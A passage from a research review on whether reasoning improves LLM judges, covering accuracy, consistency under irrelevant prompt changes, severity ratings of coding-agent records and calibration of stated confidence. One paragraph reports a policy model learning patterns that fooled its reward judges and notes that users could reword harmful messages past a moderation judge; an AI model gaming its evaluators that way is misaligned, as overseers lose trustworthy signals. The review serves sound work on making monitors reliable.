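| Direct, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4 |
| Direct, with seven examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation, compared with 4.5 points from seven worked examples, which took eight times the computation. Thinking also helped in other languages, raising average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5% on a sample of a benchmark in 23 languages.

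Safety was the exception, with thinking adding 3.5 points and a written rubric adding 11.1. The rubric described a good refusal and how to treat a model that refuses a harmless request. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking left safety accuracy at about 72%, while the rubric raised it to 84.5%. The smallest model did worse than guessing on safety with either method. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on applying a policy, so a checklist helps more than open-ended thought. Their main comparison did not include a judge that used both thinking and a rubric.

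Thinking changed few safety verdicts in either direction. The 4-billion-parameter model was right both with and without thinking on 81.5% of safety items, and wrong both times on 9.6%. It was right only with thinking on 6.2% and only without it on 2.7%. On maths and code, it was right only with thinking on 16.6% of items and only without it on 1.7%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same division between subjects when they tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped mostly in maths and coding, while judgments on safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. Reading individual cases, they found that reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, made no difference when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge drifted into irrelevant considerations. They therefore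 trained a router, a program that decides for each item whether reasoning is worthwhile.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a test of newer models, supports the point about verification. It compares 14 direct judges, which decide without reasoning, with four judges that generate text. When choosing between answers, the best direct judge matched GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. A direct judge with 4 billion parameters still fell short on factual and mathematical correctness. Comparisons with text-generating models of the same size showed that the cause was its lack of reasoning, not its size. When given a reference answer, the direct judges matched the reasoning judges on correctness, presumably because comparing an answer with a key is easier than deriving the key.

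These results suggest that reasoning will help with risk scores when the danger is hidden, for instance in a long record of an agent's actions. An openly threatening message requires much less reasoning. However, these benchmarks measure accuracy on pairs, not recall when false alarms must be rare.

### Consistency and resistance to irrelevant information

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt altered the verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert, or mentioned that one of the assistants volunteered at an animal shelter. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict.

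| Change | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claimed author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Claimed demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking improved every average. The improvement was smaller on the safety items, at 0.5 to 4.5 points, partly because the judge was already fairly consistent on them without thinking.

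A judge can more easily resist one inserted sentence than someone who learns from its mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges to provide the reward for training other models. Reasoning judges produced better models than non-reasoning judges did, if they reasoned enough and had learned from a stronger judge's reasoning. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Users who can keep rewording a harmful message until it passes might find similar weaknesses.

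Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without using correct answers. For each of 650 questions, 13 judges compared six answers in pairs, seeing every pair in both orders. A pair counts as contradictory if a judge's two verdicts disagree on which answer is better. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one model wrote all six, so their quality was similar. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt telling the judges to give a verdict without an explanation. The table shows the share of contradictory pairs for seven of the judges.

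| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 12.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

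Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges contradicted themselves more often on the easy set. On the hard set, seven did so more often and six less often. Feng and colleagues conclude that only weaker judges need the explanation. Their figures don't fit this very well, since removing the explanation made no real difference to Qwen3-4B, helped GPT-4o-mini and badly hurt the larger Qwen3-30B. The benefit of explanations was clearer for safety questions, where leaving them out increased contradictions for ten of the 13 judges on the easy set and nine on the hard set.

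The prompt removed only the visible explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still reason internally before they answer, so it did not test direct scoring in those two models. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning setting rose from low to high, but Feng and colleagues describe the gain from deeper reasoning as minor. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question and reuse them for every pair reduced contradictions by 16.1%.

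They also had the judges rate each answer separately and checked whether the higher-rated answer won the direct comparison. On the easy set, leaving out explanations lowered this agreement for nine of the 13 judges. On the hard set, it raised agreement for nine, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 32.5% to 40.4%. Explanations may therefore make ratings less reliable when the items are very similar, which is when a reviewer most needs help ordering them.

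Among newer models, reasoning seems to matter less for agreement between judges. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five frontier models the same moral scenarios with thinking on and off. Krippendorff's alpha between the models was almost the same in both modes, at 0.78 and 0.79. On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed most, thinking raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.23, but after accounting for the number of comparisons, this increase could be due to chance. Thinking also made three of the models less likely to change their verdict when the demographic details of a case changed, and made none more likely to. However, "thinking on" was not the same treatment for each model, since the average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

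### Severity ratings of coding agents

Apollo Research ran the test closest to severity scoring, comparing 16 judges on the coding-agent records discussed earlier under stability. Each judge rated the records from 1 to 10, once with its built-in thinking off and once with it set to high.

For small models, thinking raised the Spearman correlation with the reference ratings by 0.06 to 0.09. Without thinking, the correlation was 0.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.72 for GPT-5.4 Mini. For most frontier models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, and its mean absolute error fell by 0.12 points. GPT-5.5 improved only in absolute error, by 0.05 points, and thinking raised its cost by about $0.10 per rating, the largest increase of any judge.

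Apollo suggests this is because the required answer format already made the judges reason. Every judge had to write a detailed, structured rationale, and typically gave its first score 60% to 80% of the way through the answer. Apollo therefore compared a rationale alone with a rationale preceded by hidden thinking. It did not test direct scoring with no rationale, which might have done much worse or might have preserved finer differences in the token probabilities.

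Judges' rationales averaged from about 1,100 to 2,800 characters, and average length had almost no correlation with the quality of a judge's ratings. This fits Apollo's view that rationales help because of their structure. But the comparison is between different models, so it can't show how changing the length of one model's rationales would affect its ratings.

Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, can't turn thinking off completely, so their measured gains are probably too small.

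For similar tasks, the results support using thinking with small judges and a cheaper setting with most large ones. Apollo recommends Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, at $0.19 per rating, as an alternative to Opus 4.8 with thinking on, at $0.42. Without thinking, Sonnet 5 had a correlation of 0.89 with the reference, compared with 0.90 for Opus 4.8. If the ratings will trigger alarms, the operator still has to measure recall at the chosen false positive rate with thinking on and off, because two judges with nearly the same correlation can give top scores to different numbers of harmless records.

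## Reasoning and the calibration of stated confidence

When a model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer, reasoning can change both the answer and the confidence. The same applies to a moderation judge that labels a message "harmful" and gives 90% confidence in that label. By contrast, when a judge rates the severity of a coding agent's file deletion, the severity itself doesn't depend on how long the judge reasons.

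The ideal confidence also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates how often the model will solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the answer it has just written is right. Suppose a model solves a question in six runs out of ten. Before reasoning, the ideal confidence is 60% in every run. Afterwards, it is 100% in the six successful runs and 0% in the other four. A rise from 60% to 95% therefore makes the estimate better in the successful runs and worse in the others.

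### Lower calibration error with the same confidence

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer, with or without reasoning, but reasoning raises its accuracy from 60% to 85%.

| Measure | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Mean confidence | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

ECE and the Brier score both improve a great deal, although the confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify and measure this problem in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. Across five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fixed high confidence would produce a correlation of −1.

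A simple inequality helps to check published results:

$$\text{ECE} \ge |\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}|$$

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin, and in that case accuracy plus ECE gives the mean confidence.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model. One kind was trained on reasoning texts written by a stronger model (distillation), and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. On competition maths, accuracy rose from 9.7% for Qwen2.5-32B to 65.7% for its distilled version, and ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240. If both models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was about 85% and 90% respectively, so the fall in ECE would come entirely from better answers. The distilled model's confidence also better separated right answers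 from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813.

Skywork-32B, which adds reinforcement learning to the distilled model, had lower accuracy (51.3%) but lower ECE (0.183). Because accuracy was lower, better answers can't explain this second improvement in calibration. The model's implied mean confidence was only about 70%.

### The case for better calibration

The strongest evidence that reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions about facts, maths and other subjects. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every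 calibration measure used, including AUROC.

The ordinary models also had to reason step by step before answering, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning. Reasoning models explore alternatives, check their work and go back to correct mistakes. The ordinary models' reasoning is usually shorter and more direct.

The results on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, largely rule out the accuracy problem described above. In each of the three pairs below, the reasoning model is listed second.

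| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Each reasoning model got fewer answers right than its non-reasoning counterpart but had better calibration and ranking. If the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence in the GLM pair was about 89% for the non-reasoning model and 78% for the reasoning model.

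The published tables appear to contain an error. QwQ and the thinking mode of Qwen3 are different models, but their figures are identical to three decimal places on all six sets. One row is presumably a copy of the other. The three exceptions all involved other models, so leaving out either QwQ or Qwen3 still gives 27 of 30.

To find out why calibration improved, Yoon and colleagues first cut off each model's reasoning after every tenth of its length and asked for an answer and a confidence. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the reasoning went on, while their accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary models had their best Brier scores before any reasoning.

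GPT-4.1 edited the reasoning written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, removing alternatives, corrections and phrases of doubt such as "maybe". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was then asked for its answer and confidence again, using the edited reasoning.

| Reasoning text | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
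| No phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or corrections | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in the next three rows. Removing the alternatives and corrections harmed calibration the most, leaving it about as poor as with no reasoning. The remaining text was an argument for a single answer, the kind of text that also polarises token-read scores. But this edit also shortened the text, and no comparison removed an equal amount of other material, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from length.

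Removing phrases of doubt made calibration worse but ranking better. On TriviaQA, the model then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% for almost every answer. Answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so the two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the earlier, wider range had, even though both were badly calibrated.

In a third test, Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's thinking to imitate. All three models improved on both factual datasets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. The benefit therefore doesn't require special training. They also made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, but this brought no reliable gain.

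Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, cast some doubt on the explanation. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models, and also tested more alternatives. But their expressed certainty didn't match the strength of their reasoning any more often. On one maths test, the two matched in 66.1% of responses from thinking models and 67.9% from ordinary ones. GPT-4o was given the right answers, which may have influenced its labels, and the models were much smaller than those in Yoon and colleagues' main tests.

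### Rating climate and cancer evidence

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports the opposite effect in a task much closer to risk rating. The researchers took 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked models to predict the confidence level that experts had assigned to each one: low, medium, high or very high. They converted the levels to numbers from 0 to 3 and called a model overconfident if its average prediction was higher than the experts' average.

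The number is therefore the model's rating of an outside statement on an ordered scale, not its confidence in its own answer. "Overconfidence" here means what the section on stability called leaning.

Gemini 2.5 Flash lets developers limit how many tokens it uses for thinking. When the limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its confidence ratings went from 6% too high to 21.3% too high. The researchers repeated the test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. On these, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with a limit of 320 tokens.

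Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% without thinking, 45.0% at the best token limit, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the early gain to 45.0% could be due to chance. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was introduced and was 62.2% at the maximum.

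An operator who changes a judge's thinking budget may therefore need a new threshold, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Recalibration may not be enough, because the fall in accuracy suggests that the order of some statements' scores also changed. This evidence comes from one model released in 2025.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than reasoning, because letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its best accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. However, the climate reports are public and print the experts' confidence right after each statement, so a search could find the rating that was withheld from the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much search would help with a message whose rating nobody has published.

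### Four prompts for more reasoning

In June 2026, Hiremath and Hiremath reported in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that the amount of reasoning affects calibration unevenly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions on topics such as counting, probability and logic, and ran each of four prompts three times. The prompts asked for a direct answer, two or three sentences of reasoning, a structured solution, or a full solution that tried several approaches and checked the work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning.

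The last column below adds accuracy to the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy).

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Published ECE | Confidence gap | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 | 95.4% |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 | 98.1% |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 | 98.9% |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 | 98.4% |

Hiremath and Hiremath's ECE values are wrong unless the ECE and confidence gap columns describe different answers. ECE can't be smaller than the confidence gap, yet it is smaller in every row. With no reasoning, the gap implies an ECE of at least 0.493, more than ten times the published figure. They use these values to conclude that light reasoning is the most dangerous.

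The confidence gap, however, showed the most overconfidence without reasoning and about half as much with light or heavy reasoning. Mean confidence stayed between 95% and 99%, so the gap shrank mainly because accuracy rose, almost exactly as in the example of the model that always states 95%.

The paper attributes overconfidence to "lock-in", in which the model settles on an answer early and everything it then writes makes that answer look better supported. In one example that fits this explanation well, the model was told that all A are B and all B are C, and it wrongly agreed that all C are A with a confidence of 1.0, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. But the explanation is too strong as a general account. It assumes that reasoning never changes whether the answer is right, yet accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first prompt and the last. The results are also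 uncertain because only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable trick-question answers with a readable confidence. The model might be more likely to leave out its confidence when it is unsure, which would make the remaining answers look overconfident.

### More thinking by the same model

Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with built-in reasoning set to low, medium and high. On difficult science questions (GPQA), going from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence probably rose by about 5 points, because ECE would otherwise have fallen by the full 10.8. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse.

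Another test used only questions that a model answered wrongly at all three reasoning levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence, and better answers can't distort the comparison. Going from low to high reasoning raised mean confidence in these wrong answers by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The test doesn't show whether more reasoning also made mistakes harder to spot, because that depends on how much confidence rose for right answers, which it leaves out.

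One possible reason is that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, confidence on a scale of ten labelled levels predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For confidence read from token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models. If reasoning strengthens a model's commitment to its answer, it could raise stated confidence even when the answer is wrong, but this is still a conjecture.

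In newer models, more reasoning shows no clear benefit or harm to calibration. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model also gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and reasoning level. Higher reasoning levels produced wider ranges, indicating less confidence, but did not significantly change how often the ranges contained the true value. Some models also answered more questions at higher levels, so their results at different levels don't cover exactly the same questions.

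*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports much stronger evidence against reasoning, but a scoring problem probably explains most of it. Five models forecast 300 events, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst ECE, at 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, although 60% of the events did not happen and its answers were right 65.3% of the time. It seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Its average confidence was 80.1%, which suggests it was overconfident by about 15 points rather than the 39.5 its ECE implies. The study also compares different models, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

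### Training, length and unanswered questions

Zeng and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning training depends on the subject. On maths and science, both kinds of reasoning model had lower expected calibration error than the ordinary models. On factual questions, the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were worse calibrated than ordinary ones, and reinforcement learning only partly corrected this. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 on both kinds of question.

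The smaller reasoning models also rarely abstained from questions they couldn't answer. On two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unanswered, while its distilled version left only 76. On the questions that only the distilled version attempted, its accuracy was 3.7% and its ECE was 0.717. The equivalent in risk scoring would be a judge that guesses with high confidence instead of reporting "not enough information".

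Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy and confidence on the science questions. ECE stayed roughly level up to about 10,000 tokens, then rose modestly for the smaller models. The models determined the length of their reasoning and tend to write more about harder questions, so this result doesn't show that longer reasoning lowers confidence. It is compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that a higher reasoning setting raises confidence on the same questions.

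### What could explain the conflict

The table compares the main studies. The amount of reasoning refers to variation within the same model.

| Study | What the model rates | Type of reasoning | Amount of reasoning | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Its own answer | Built in | Cut short or extended | Facts, maths, other subjects | Better, with no reliable gain from extension |
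| Zeng and colleagues | Its own answer | Built in | Chosen by the model | Facts, maths, science | Better on maths and science, worse on facts for smaller models |
| Mei and colleagues | Its own answer | Built in | Three levels | Facts, science, other subjects | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Hobor and colleagues | Its own estimate | Built in | Three levels | Population statistics | No clear change |
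| Lacombe and colleagues | An outside statement | Built in | 0 to 24,576 tokens | Climate and cancer evidence | Ratings rose further above the experts' |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Its own answer | Prompted | Four prompts | Trick questions | Smaller confidence gap, mainly from accuracy |

Lacombe and colleagues' results could look so different because their models rated outside statements rather than their own answers. A model can check its own answer by trying another method, but thinking adds no new evidence about a climate statement. None of these experiments used the same model for both tasks, so this explanation is untested.

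Yoon and colleagues partly tested the difference between built-in and prompted reasoning. Their models without reasoning training improved after seeing examples of slow thinking, so the way a model reasons matters even without that training. Hiremath and Hiremath's prompts mostly asked for more steps, and only the last asked for several approaches.

The amount of reasoning is the best-tested difference. Cutting a reasoning model's thinking short made calibration worse, but extending it or raising a thinking budget did not consistently improve calibration. Both findings would make sense if most of the benefit comes from considering alternatives, and a model given more time often only adds arguments for its current answer.

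The split between knowledge and calculation only partly explains when reasoning improves calibration. Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. tested the same two models on factual questions and got opposite results. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA (ECE of 0.042 against 0.129) but worse on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623).

Unanswered questions don't fully explain this reversal. On the factual questions that both models attempted, Zeng and colleagues found almost equal accuracy (17.5% and 17.4%), but the reasoning model still had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591). Yoon and colleagues also made the model reason about its confidence, but this extra step doesn't explain the reversal either, since removing it raised ECE on TriviaQA only to 0.063.

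Question difficulty is a more plausible explanation. Both models got over 70% of TriviaQA right but only about 17% of the shared questions in the other study. When a model hasn't learned an obscure fact, further reasoning may produce reasons to believe a guess without any way to check it. The two studies also used different prompts and confidence scales, so a proper test would sort the questions in one dataset by difficulty and compare the same models at each level.

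### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training may also affect calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. But Zeng and colleagues found that models trained this way were usually better calibrated than distilled ones. Their smaller reinforcement-learning models started from distilled models that were already badly overconfident, which may have left more room for improvement.

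A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to state 60% instead of 95%. Finlay and colleagues therefore add a reward for the stated confidence $p$:

$$1 - (p - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 95% earns an average reward of 0.64, while stating 60% earns 0.76, the highest possible average. The model also states a confidence before reasoning, and the reward for that number compares it with the share of several attempts that succeed.

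On a maths test, this method reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that asked for confidence only once. Its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the best method's, so better answers don't explain the improvement. Like TRIAGE, it needs training examples with known answers.
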